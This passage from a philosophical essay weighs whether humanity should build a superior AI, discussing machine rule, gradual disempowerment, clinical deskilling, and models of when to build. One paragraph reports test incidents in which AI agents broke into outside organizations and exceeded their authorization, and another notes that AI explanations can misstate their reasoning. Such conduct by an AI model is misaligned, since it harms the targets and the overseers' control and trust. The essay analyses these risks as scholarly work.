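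Estlund still cares about good decisions. If fairness were all that mattered, he says, we could replace elections with coin flips, which treat everyone equally because no one can influence the result. He compares democracy to a jury trial. A verdict binds the jailer even when it is wrong, because a trial tends to get the right answer and uses a procedure people can generally accept. A vigilante has no right to overrule the verdict, even if he knows the truth.

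By this standard, a superior machine would have no authority merely because it was right. Reasonable people would disagree about whether to trust it, especially if they couldn't check its answers. But Estlund doesn't think all bosses are illegitimate, as he explains in Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006). Elsewhere in his book he argues that refusing consent has no force when it is wrong to refuse. After a plane crash, a flight attendant organizing help for the injured may have authority over an unhurt passenger, whether or not the passenger agrees. A machine that coordinated hospitals during a pandemic might have similar authority, but it would end with the emergency.

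The philosopher Jason Brennan defends epistocracy without the step that Estlund attacks. Bet On It's *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* reports his view that rule by well-informed and rational people is at least less unjust than letting everyone vote. Brennan doesn't have to say that experts have a right to rule, only that incompetent voters have no right to impose their decisions on others. Someone could similarly argue that governments have handled nuclear weapons so badly that they have lost the right to control them. That might be a reason to take the weapons away, but giving them to a machine would need a separate argument.

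### When nobody can follow the reasons

In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the legal scholar John Danaher applies Estlund's worry to computers. He uses *algocracy* for a system in which algorithms shape and limit people's part in public decisions. He argues that a legitimate procedure must let people take part in it and understand it, and that growing reliance on algorithms threatens the legitimacy of government because it reduces both.

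Danaher accepts that algorithms may produce better outcomes, and even fairer ones if their designers manage to remove human prejudices. But he argues against judging a procedure by its outcomes alone, because a court could then treat witnesses cruelly whenever this made its verdicts more accurate. He also argues against ignoring outcomes, since a respectful procedure could lead to terrible decisions. People therefore have to weigh better results against the loss of participation and understanding.

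Danaher's example is an Amazon warehouse where software assigns each item to whatever shelf has room, so a book may sit beside a toaster. The arrangement is efficient, and the workers know that is its purpose, but they can't find anything without the software. He thinks a government could end up like this, starting with simple systems and gradually coming to depend on ones nobody can understand.

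Suppose a machine confines everyone in one district during the pandemic and leaves the next district free, and deaths fall. The residents know that the machine aims to save lives. Danaher says knowing the aim isn't enough, because respecting people as equals means letting them examine and challenge the factors behind an order they must obey. He thinks such systems would be hard to make understandable. Companies and governments keep many of them secret, programs that learn from data often can't show why they reached a result, and each new program interacts with many others. He was writing about the data-mining programs of his time, but his argument applies more strongly to a machine valued entirely for thinking what people can't.

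*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* replies that opacity undermines legitimacy only through the violations of people's rights it causes. For instance, a woman who can't find out why the machine confined her can't show that it had the wrong address. If this is the main problem, a court could partly remedy it by lifting any order for which the machine gave no reasons that people could check. This would protect her, but it would also lift some correct orders, and it would work only if the reasons given were the real ones. An AI system can write a plausible explanation that doesn't match how it reached its answer.

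Danaher thinks people would lose too much by rejecting algorithms. He considers ways of keeping both the algorithms and human participation, such as having people review what the algorithms do, but doubts that any of them would be enough alone. His argument is therefore a reason not to make a machine our ruler, but not an absolute one. Someone could accept it and still choose to be ruled by a machine if they thought the alternative was extinction.

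### A guardian with limits

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel makes roughly that choice, but wants the ruler to be temporary. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), he argues that nobody can stop technology from advancing, that small groups will become able to do more damage, and that people will become less able to watch for it. He also thinks a limited guardian would be much easier to build than a superintelligence that reliably shared human values. His 2012 paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, presents the guardian as a way to delay or permanently prevent the Singularity, which is roughly what Good called an intelligence explosion.

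The guardian would control a huge number of robots and have access to worldwide surveillance. Goertzel calls it mildly superhuman, though he imagines its intelligence as far above people's as people's is above apes'. It would work to abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity, and would prevent anyone from developing technology that could stop it. Its designers would give it strong inhibitions against changing its own goals, rapidly increasing its intelligence, or doing anything that a large majority of people would oppose if they knew in advance. It would also have to consider suggestions that it had misunderstood its goals, and give up control within 200 years.

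Unlike an adviser, such a guardian might find a secret laboratory before anyone released a virus, and it could enforce disarmament between countries that can't trust each other's promises. Goertzel dislikes bosses, but he compares the guardian to government, which he considers unpleasant but necessary.

The limits are weaker than they look. A majority rule doesn't protect minorities, and the guardian itself would have to predict what the majority would think. At the end of the 200 years it would hand control to a more intelligent AI, so people would never get it back. Goertzel admits that setting it up would require either far more cooperation between governments than exists today or one party acting without everyone else's permission. Estlund's question would then apply to a party that acted alone as well as to the machine.

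According to LessWrong's *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon object that building a safe guardian would mean solving most, if not all, of the problems of building a safe superintelligence. In response to similar worries, Goertzel argues that a machine designed to pursue certain goals has no reason to change them. That may be right, but it doesn't help if the designers specified the goals badly. He concedes that the guardian might misread its goals, including the goal of listening to people who point out such errors. An inhibition against changing its goals would then preserve the mistake.

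Much weaker AI systems have already failed to stay within their limits. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) describes similar failures at Anthropic. In September, OpenAI shelved the planned release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it had not reliably kept to what it was authorized to do in internal safety tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

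These failures are a reason not to assume that a delegate will respect its limits just because people have set them. But they happened during tests, some of them badly set up, so we can't tell much from them about how often an agent in ordinary use would exceed its authority. They also don't show that the agents were seeking power. METR, a research group that investigated the Hugging Face attack, thought it was mainly an attempt to find out how the test's scoring worked. OpenAI contained its agents, but it didn't work out until July 20 that they were probably behind an attack that had begun on July 11. An outbreak that doubles every three days would grow eightfold in those nine days.

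James Lovelock, the scientist who proposed that living things help to keep the Earth fit for life, offered a reason to trust superior machines even without built-in limits. In his 2019 book *Novacene* he predicted electronic beings that might think 10,000 times as fast as people. He expected them to want to preserve organic life, because living things help to keep the Earth cool and extreme heat would threaten the machines as well as us.

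This is a reason for the machines to preserve plants and plankton, but much less clearly a reason to preserve people, who have been warming the planet. The machines might also find another way to cool it, such as shading it from space. And a planet can be cool enough for machines without producing food for eight billion people. Lovelock himself thought the machines might regard us much as we regard plants. If they cared only about keeping the planet cool, they would have no reason to stop a virus that killed only humans.

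### Control without a decision

People might also lose control to a machine without deciding to put it in charge. Suppose a health minister follows the machine's advice in three outbreaks, and it works each time. In the fourth, she prefers a different plan. If she overrules the machine and people die, everyone will blame her, but if she follows it and people die, she can say she took the best advice available. So she follows it. Her successors do the same, and eventually the ministry stops paying for epidemiologists whose plans nobody uses. The machine is still officially an adviser, but the government can no longer refuse its advice because nobody is left to draw up another plan.

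*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this could happen to a whole civilization. Economies, governments and cultures serve people tolerably well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work. In the United States, labor receives about 60 percent of national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy. If machines did the work more cheaply, most people would lose their wages and therefore their influence over what companies produce. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI companies would also have less reason to listen to its citizens.

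In this account, people could lose their influence without any machine rebelling or anyone wanting it to happen. A company that insists on human oversight loses business to one that doesn't. Students avoid training for jobs that machines may soon take, which makes the machines more necessary. The changes also reinforce one another, because companies that grow rich from AI can spend the money on influencing politics and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues think that people might live comfortably for some time while losing their influence, but that in the worst case they could no longer afford land, energy or food. They conclude that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent this.

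Many countries that live on oil are undemocratic, which gives some support to the point about taxes. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so a government that doesn't need its citizens' labor may still answer to them if it has strong institutions. Norwegians still staff the government, the police and the army, however, and Kulveit and colleagues worry about a state that no longer needs its citizens even for that. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A long interruption would give people time to see what was happening and respond. The account is best read as describing pressures that people could resist, though doing so would require a kind of coordination that people often fail to achieve.

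Loss of skill is one of these pressures, and researchers have tried to measure it in colonoscopy. A doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centers that in late 2021 introduced AI to point out possible growths. After that, the date of an examination determined whether the doctor had AI help. The researchers compared 795 unaided examinations from the three months before the change with 648 unaided examinations from the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent.

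The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience doesn't explain the fall. The higher proportion of men among the later patients doesn't explain it either, since men have more adenomas. But the researchers did not randomly assign patients to the earlier or later period, and other things changed between the two. The centers did almost twice as many examinations after the AI was introduced, mainly because Poland had suspended a screening program, which left room for more patients from the waiting list. The study also lacks data on how long the doctors spent looking. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers this an important omission and suspects that the two groups of patients still differed in ways the analysis missed. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

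A later study in Norway, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it, and after they lost access to it. The researchers measured skill by the share of examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least five millimeters, which tracks adenoma detection but isn't the same thing.

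| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found that the less experienced doctors did about as well after losing the AI as they had before getting it, though some of them did only a few examinations in the last phase. The experienced doctors may have lost a little skill, but probably not as much as the Polish study's main estimate. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review of the field, calls the evidence on deskilling inconsistent.

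The doctors in both studies had learned to work without AI and used it for only a matter of months. The health ministry in the example would face a different problem after thirty years, when the people who knew how to plan for an outbreak had retired and nobody had trained replacements. It could reduce the danger by having staff regularly make their own plans before seeing the machine's. That would cost money, and the better the machine's advice was, the more wasteful the exercise would seem.

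### If machines outlive humanity, has the species continued?

According to Goertzel, the AI researcher Hugo de Garis divides people into two camps on this question. *Terrans* think humanity's survival matters above all. *Cosmists* think that if machines are more intelligent, more creative and perhaps more conscious and loving than people, we have no reason to regret being replaced. De Garis expects machines to make humanity obsolete and encourages people to see this as desirable.

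If only our machines survived, humanity would not have survived in the biological sense. A species is a population of living things related by descent, so ours is extinct once the last human being dies. A Cosmist can reply that biology is not what people care about most. Few of us would call it a catastrophe if our descendants slowly evolved into another species over a million years. Machines that had learned from human books and continued human science and music might also be our heirs, much as adopted children are.

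The comparison with evolution is incomplete, because in ordinary evolution parents raise children who resemble them, and no generation has to die early to make room for the next. If machines took over after a pandemic, billions of people would have died, and the survival of their music would not make up for that. Succession would be easier to accept if everyone freely chose not to have children, or gradually merged with machines. De Garis doubts that merging would preserve much, because the machine part would soon be so much more powerful that the human part made no difference.

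It also matters whether the machines would be conscious. If they felt nothing, they could fill a galaxy and do great science, but nobody would be there to enjoy it. Stewart (2024) argues in *The human biological advantage over AI* that no machine can have real emotions, because these depend on a biological nervous system that engineers can't build or simulate. He concludes that machines could never fully understand suffering or be fit to lead. But he doesn't show that engineers can't build or simulate such a system, and a machine might understand that suffering is bad without having suffered as people do. His argument is also about who should be in charge, so even if it succeeds, it doesn't settle what counts as survival.

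Accepting machine successors changes the goal of Good's argument, which offered the machine as a way to protect people from dangers such as war and disease. If successors count, the machine in the pandemic example could let the virus kill everyone and still achieve "survival" by keeping itself running. People would then have no need for its solutions, or for checking them. Wanting a successor may be an honest reason to build the machine, but a person hoping to live through the pandemic doesn't have to accept it. A defender of Good who argues that we need the machine because a virus could kill everyone can't also count that outcome as a success because the machine outlived us.

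## The risk of building against the risk of waiting

Good's seventh premise is that building a superior machine is less dangerous than going without it. Without one, people face *background risk*, the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from causes other than superintelligence, such as an engineered pandemic. If they build one, they face *transition risk*, the one-off chance that creating superintelligence causes such a catastrophe. Background risk adds up while people wait, but they can use the time to make the machine safer. They can therefore build soon, build later or never build, and Good committed himself to building soon when he wrote "early".

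### How long is it worth waiting?

In his 2026 paper on timing, Bostrom lists a very simple model from 2021 among the earlier work. It assumes that people care only about humanity's survival and can build the machine whenever they like, that a successful machine ends all other risk, and that a failed one kills everyone.

Let *h* be the background risk per year and *r* the transition risk at the moment people build the machine. The chance that humanity survives a wait of *t* years is e^(−*ht*), so the chance that it survives both the wait and the machine is

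e^(−*ht*) × (1 − *r*)

Now suppose that safety research makes *r* fall at a rate of *k* a year. Waiting one more year lowers the transition risk by about *kr*. It also adds a chance *h* of some other catastrophe, which makes a difference only if the machine would have worked, so the cost is about *h*(1 − *r*). People should wait while the gain is larger than the cost and build when the two are equal, which happens at

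*r* = *h* / (*h* + *k*)

If *h* is 0.1 percent and *k* is 10 percent, they should build when the transition risk has fallen to about 1 percent. If *h* is 1 percent and *k* is still 10 percent, they should build when the transition risk has fallen to about 9 percent.

The table shows what happens if the transition risk starts at 20 percent, with *h* at 0.1 percent and *k* at 10 percent.

| Years of waiting | Chance of surviving the wait | Transition risk by then | Overall chance of survival |
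|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 20% | 80% |
| 10 | 99.0% | 7.4% | 91.7% |
| 20 | 98.0% | 2.7% | 95.4% |
| 30 | 97.0% | 1.0% | 96.1% |
| 50 | 95.1% | 0.1% | 95.0% |
| 100 | 90.5% | almost 0 | 90.5% |

The best wait is about 30 years, but most of the benefit comes in the first ten. Building too early is much worse than building too late. The result is 16 percentage points below the best if we build at once, but only about one point below if we wait 20 years too long.

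If safety research achieves nothing, *k* is zero and the formula gives *h*/*h*, or 1. Under the model, people should then build at once at any risk short of certainty. This follows from the assumption that background risk never goes away. At 0.1 percent a year, humanity has an even chance of lasting about 700 years and roughly one chance in 22,000 of lasting 10,000. Over the long run, its chance of surviving without the machine is zero, so the model already assumes what Good's argument has to prove, that human survival depends on building the machine.

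Even with that assumption, building early does badly in the example. Building at once would be best only if safety research reduced the transition risk by no more than 0.4 percent a year, or if background risk were at least 2.5 percent a year, which would give humanity about one chance in twelve of surviving the next century.

### How large is the background risk?

Natural dangers contribute very little to the risk of extinction. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (2019), Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall concluded from our species' 200,000 years of survival that the yearly chance of extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. We have no comparable record for weapons invented in the last hundred years, so estimates of their risk are mostly informed guesses.

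In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in six, including one in ten from unaligned AI. His estimates for the other risks add up to about 9 percent, or slightly under 0.1 percent a year. He gives engineered pandemics a one in thirty chance, and nuclear war and climate change about one in a thousand each. More than half of the 9 percent comes from dangers he classes as unforeseen or "other", so nobody can check that part of the estimate threat by threat.

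The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 exercise in which top forecasters and specialists debated human extinction, produced lower figures. The forecasters' median estimate for extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 0.38 percent, and the specialists' was 3 percent. Their median estimates for extinction from any cause were 1 percent and 6 percent. Subtracting the AI medians from these is crude, but it suggests a risk from other causes of about 0.6 percent for the forecasters and 3 percent for the specialists.

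The charity evaluator GiveWell modeled the effects of AI arriving sooner, using an older survey from a conference held by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The median participant put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 19 percent, of which 5 points came from advanced AI. Spread over the 85 years from 2015, the other 14 points come to about 0.18 percent a year. On those figures, if rushing to get AI a year earlier raised AI risk from 5 percent to about 5.2 percent, humanity would be no safer.

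| Source of the estimate | Risk per year without AI | Build when transition risk falls to (*k* = 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Tournament forecasters | 0.008% | 0.08% |
| Tournament specialists | 0.04% | 0.4% |
| Ord | 0.09% | 0.9% |
| Conference participants | 0.18% | 1.7% |

The highest of these estimates is more than twenty times the lowest, and nobody can check them against a record of past extinctions. They differ partly because Ord counts any permanent loss of humanity's prospects, while the others count only extinction. People who attend a conference on global catastrophes may also be unusually worried about them. But even the highest estimate is far below the 2.5 percent a year that would justify building at once in the example.

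### When the assumptions fail

A successful machine might reduce background risk without ending it, so humanity's future would still be limited. If people aim to make that future as long as possible on average, and success lowers the yearly risk from *h* to *h′*, they should build when *r* falls to (*h* − *h′*)/(*h* + *k*). A machine that halved a background risk of 0.1 percent would be worth building at a transition risk of about 0.5 percent instead of 1 percent. *Summary*, a digest of the philosopher David Thorstad's paper *High Risk, Low Reward*, similarly states that reducing existential risk is overwhelmingly valuable only if people can eliminate most risks and the world improves quickly.

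To end all other risk, the machine would have to stop every government from starting a catastrophic war and every laboratory from releasing a plague, for as long as humanity lasts. That seems to require something closer to a ruler than an adviser. If so, *r* should include the chance that people survive but permanently lose control of their future.

The model also assumes that AI becomes safer while people put off building it. Bostrom expects the fastest progress after the machine is built but before it is released, when researchers can test the machine itself and use its help. Until then, they can study only weaker systems. In one of his scenarios, the transition risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for almost four months after the machine is built, 25 percent a year for the following year, and much more slowly after that. This would cut a risk of 20 percent to between 10 and 11 percent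 in 16 months. The rates are illustrative, but if progress follows a similar pattern, a short delay just before release is worth more than the same delay today. If a halt to AI development also stopped most safety research, however, *k*, the rate at which the risk falls, would be close to zero and waiting would achieve very little.

Background risk may not stay constant either. Suppose it starts at 0.1 percent a year but falls by 1 percent a year, perhaps because countries disarm and get better at stopping outbreaks. Humanity then has roughly a 90 percent chance of surviving indefinitely without the machine. If safety research made no progress, people should never build a machine with a transition risk above about 10 percent, whereas in the original model they should build it at once even at 99 percent.

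*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) discusses the idea that we are living through a "time of perils", a single period in which civilization either becomes secure or perishes. In Aschenbrenner's 2020 version, which Bostrom summarizes, people can already build doomsday weapons but are not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. Faster growth might make humanity safer in the long run by shortening this period, even if it increased the danger for a while. AI could speed up that growth, but the safety would come from wealth, which people can gain without a superior mind.

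Background risk could also rise, which is probably the best reason for building early. Bostrom thinks systems just short of superintelligence might set off a major war or spread the ability to make biological weapons. But AI development would itself cause much of this extra danger, so slowing development could reduce background risk as well as transition risk.

### Bostrom's surgery

Bostrom's paper may look like a strong defense of the seventh premise. He rejects the comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, because someone who refuses to play roulette is safe. He instead compares humanity to a patient with advanced heart disease who might die during surgery but will certainly die without it. About 170,000 people die every day, and he expects an aligned superintelligence to cure diseases and reverse aging.

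His first calculation compares building the machine immediately with never building it. He assumes that people now alive have 40 more years on average, and that success would keep their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the machine kills everyone with probability *x*, building it increases life expectancy whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 exceeds 40, which is true for any risk below about 97 percent.

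More generally, let *m*₀ and *m*₁ be people's yearly chance of dying before and after a successful launch, and *q*₀ and *q*₁ the quality of their lives before and after. Building at once increases the expected amount of good life if the risk is below

1 − (*q*₀*m*₁)/(*q*₁*m*₀)

The result depends heavily on how much longer people would live. If success added only 20 years, the limit would fall to 33 percent, or to 67 percent if life also became twice as good.

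When Bostrom allows for safety progress, people should build once the transition risk falls to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *k*). The formula is the same as for a machine that reduces background risk without ending it, except that the death rate of individuals replaces the risk to humanity. The best wait is much shorter because *m*₀ is 2.5 percent a year, 25 times the background risk in the earlier example. If the transition risk starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, Bostrom gets a best wait of about eight months, compared with 30 years when the aim is for humanity to survive.

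On Bostrom's assumptions, more than half the people now alive would die during a 30-year wait, so they have a real interest in hurrying. But humanity would have about an 81 percent chance of surviving if it waited only eight months, compared with 96 percent if it waited 30 years. Everyone now alive could die of old age without humanity ending, because others would have been born in the meantime. Bostrom leaves the survival of humanity for later work, which he says "might never get done", so his paper can't by itself support the seventh premise.

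The later versions of the model change the best wait in the same example, but it stays short. If people value each future year 3 percent less than the year before, the best wait rises to 2.6 years. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good, the best choice is to build at once. If extra years also matter less to people who already expect many, the best wait is 1.1 years, when the risk is 17.9 percent.

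Bostrom also considers people who don't know how dangerous their machine is and test it repeatedly. A machine fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk, so one with a 20 percent chance of killing everyone passes four tests out of five. In a scenario where the machine arrives in five years, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 percent.

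His practical advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth," meaning that people should develop the machine quickly, then be ready to pause briefly before releasing it. He adds that his analysis doesn't establish any particular policy. Even on his approach, better treatments for aging would justify a longer wait, because fewer people would die before the launch.

### Critics and replies

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström is dismayed that Bostrom, who did much to make people worry about human extinction, considers only people alive today. Häggström calls the passage that sets future generations aside a "deniability clause". If critics call the advice reckless, Bostrom can reply that he was only working out what follows from one moral view. Häggström holds Bostrom responsible for publishing this analysis first and leaving the one that counts later generations for a future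 that may never come.

Part of this criticism seems unfair, since the limitation is clear from the paper's introduction and philosophers often study one moral view at a time. But the surgery comparison and the slogan about harbors both sound like advice to humanity, and someone who remembers only those could easily forget the limitation.

Häggström's objection about consent is stronger. A heart patient decides whether to have the operation, but a company that launched superintelligence would be making that decision for everyone. Häggström thinks the company should first have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and he points out that Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss consent. A defender of Bostrom could answer that waiting would also be imposed on people, including some dying of cancer who might gladly take the risk. But this shows only that people's interests conflict,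 not that a company has the right to settle the conflict for them.

Readers raised similar objections online, and Bostrom answered some of them. One reader compared a 97 percent chance that everyone dies with a plan to kill 97 percent of people by lottery so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. Life expectancy is the same in both cases, and the plan leaves survivors who could have children, yet almost everyone would find it monstrous. Bostrom replied that his first calculation shows only that life expectancy increases, not that a 97 percent risk is acceptable. He added that killing people by lottery may be morally different from allowing technology to advance, and that the lottery would produce extremely unequal outcomes.

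These are good reasons to reject the lottery, but they don't remove the problem it reveals. If people care about humanity's future as well as their own lives, extinction is worse than the same number of deaths with survivors left to carry on. Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences. He said that the view in his paper was not the one he would endorse overall, though he thinks it deserves some weight alongside others. He also argued that governments behave more as if they cared about their present citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live.

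That may be true, but even a little concern for later generations could justify a much longer wait. One reader suggested considering a case where people give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of the future. In the example where the transition risk starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, they could then wait almost eleven years instead of eight months, which would reduce the risk at launch from nearly 19 percent to about 6 percent.

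### Near-certain failure, and the value of growth

Yudkowsky and Soares would put *r*, the transition risk, close to 1 for any superintelligence built with present methods. Even a risk that high doesn't imply a permanent ban. If the transition risk is 95 percent and falls at 10 percent a year, with a background risk of 0.1 percent a year, the best wait is about 46 years and gives humanity about a 95 percent chance of survival. If the transition risk falls at only 1 percent a year, the best wait is about 235 years and the chance of survival is 72 percent. Their proposal to create more intelligent human researchers is a way to increase *k*, the rate at which the risk falls, and could be worth a long delay if it worked.

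In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones supposes that AI makes people's consumption grow by 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction, and he works out when society should stop using it. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of happiness, society should continue for 40 years. People would then be about 55 times as rich and have run a one-in-three risk of extinction. If extra consumption loses its value faster, so that happiness approaches a ceiling, society should stop after four or five years, having run a risk of about 4 percent.

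Someone who already has enough to eat and a comfortable home gains little from another doubling of income, but has a whole life to lose. Bostrom notes that people in Jones's model should accept much more danger if AI also makes them live longer. Economic growth and centuries of extra life are both possible reasons to accept a risk of extinction. But someone who accepts it for either reason is trading some of humanity's safety for wealth or longer life, so neither reason supports the seventh premise, which requires the machine to make humanity safer.

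### Rivals who will not wait

In the example, one person or body decides for everyone. In reality, several governments and companies could build the machine, and each may accept more risk than is best for humanity. A government that fears invasion might put the chance of its own destruction at 1 percent a year, ten times the yearly risk to humanity in the example. It would then accept a transition risk of about 9 percent instead of 1 percent, and people in every other country would share the danger.

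Competition can produce the same result even if a developer cares only about humanity. Suppose it thinks there is a chance *c* each year that a rival will build the machine first, and that the rival's machine would be more dangerous by an amount *d*. Waiting then has an additional yearly cost of *c* × *d*, and the developer should build when the transition risk falls to

(*h* + *cd*) / (*h* + *k*)

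If the rival has a 20 percent chance of finishing first each year, and its machine would be 10 percentage points more likely to kill everyone, this comes to about 21 percent. A developer facing a transition risk of 20 percent should therefore build at once instead of waiting 30 years. If it thought its rival was equally careful, *d* would be zero and it should still wait until the risk was about 1 percent. Two developers who each believe the other is more reckless may therefore both rush, although both would prefer that neither did. This is a more precise version of Good's 1998 fear about international competition.

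For similar reasons, sharing a safety technique could sometimes increase the danger. If the technique cut the transition risk from 12 percent to 5 percent, the frightened government would build immediately, although humanity would benefit from waiting. But if the government would otherwise have built as soon as the risk reached 9 percent, the technique would make everyone safer. It would do harm only if something, such as a treaty or the end of a crisis, would have stopped the government before then.

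Some of the competitors have begun to call for a slower pace. Häggström had criticized Amodei for insisting, in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, on developing more capable AI. But in September 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reports that he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking global cooperation. Anthropic committed to accepting the evaluators whatever other companies did, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

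A delay of a year or two would help, though how much depends on when it came. If the transition risk is 20 percent and falls at 10 percent a year, a two-year delay would raise the chance of survival from 80 to about 83.5 percent. If researchers already had the finished machine and made progress as fast as in Bostrom's scenario, a 16-month delay would raise the chance to about 89 percent. Evaluators could help even without causing a delay, because a developer that could see its rival was being careful would have less reason to rush.

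Bostrom thinks a pause is least likely to backfire if the leading developer uses some of its lead to take extra precautions, since the pause ends when a competitor catches up. But he puts current leads at only a few months. A government ban could last longer, but it might exempt military projects or become permanent, and enforcing an international ban might require worldwide surveillance. He also warns that chips and algorithms could keep improving during a pause, so that AI would advance suddenly when it ended. A pause that only careful developers observed could be worse than none, since it would give reckless ones time to get ahead.
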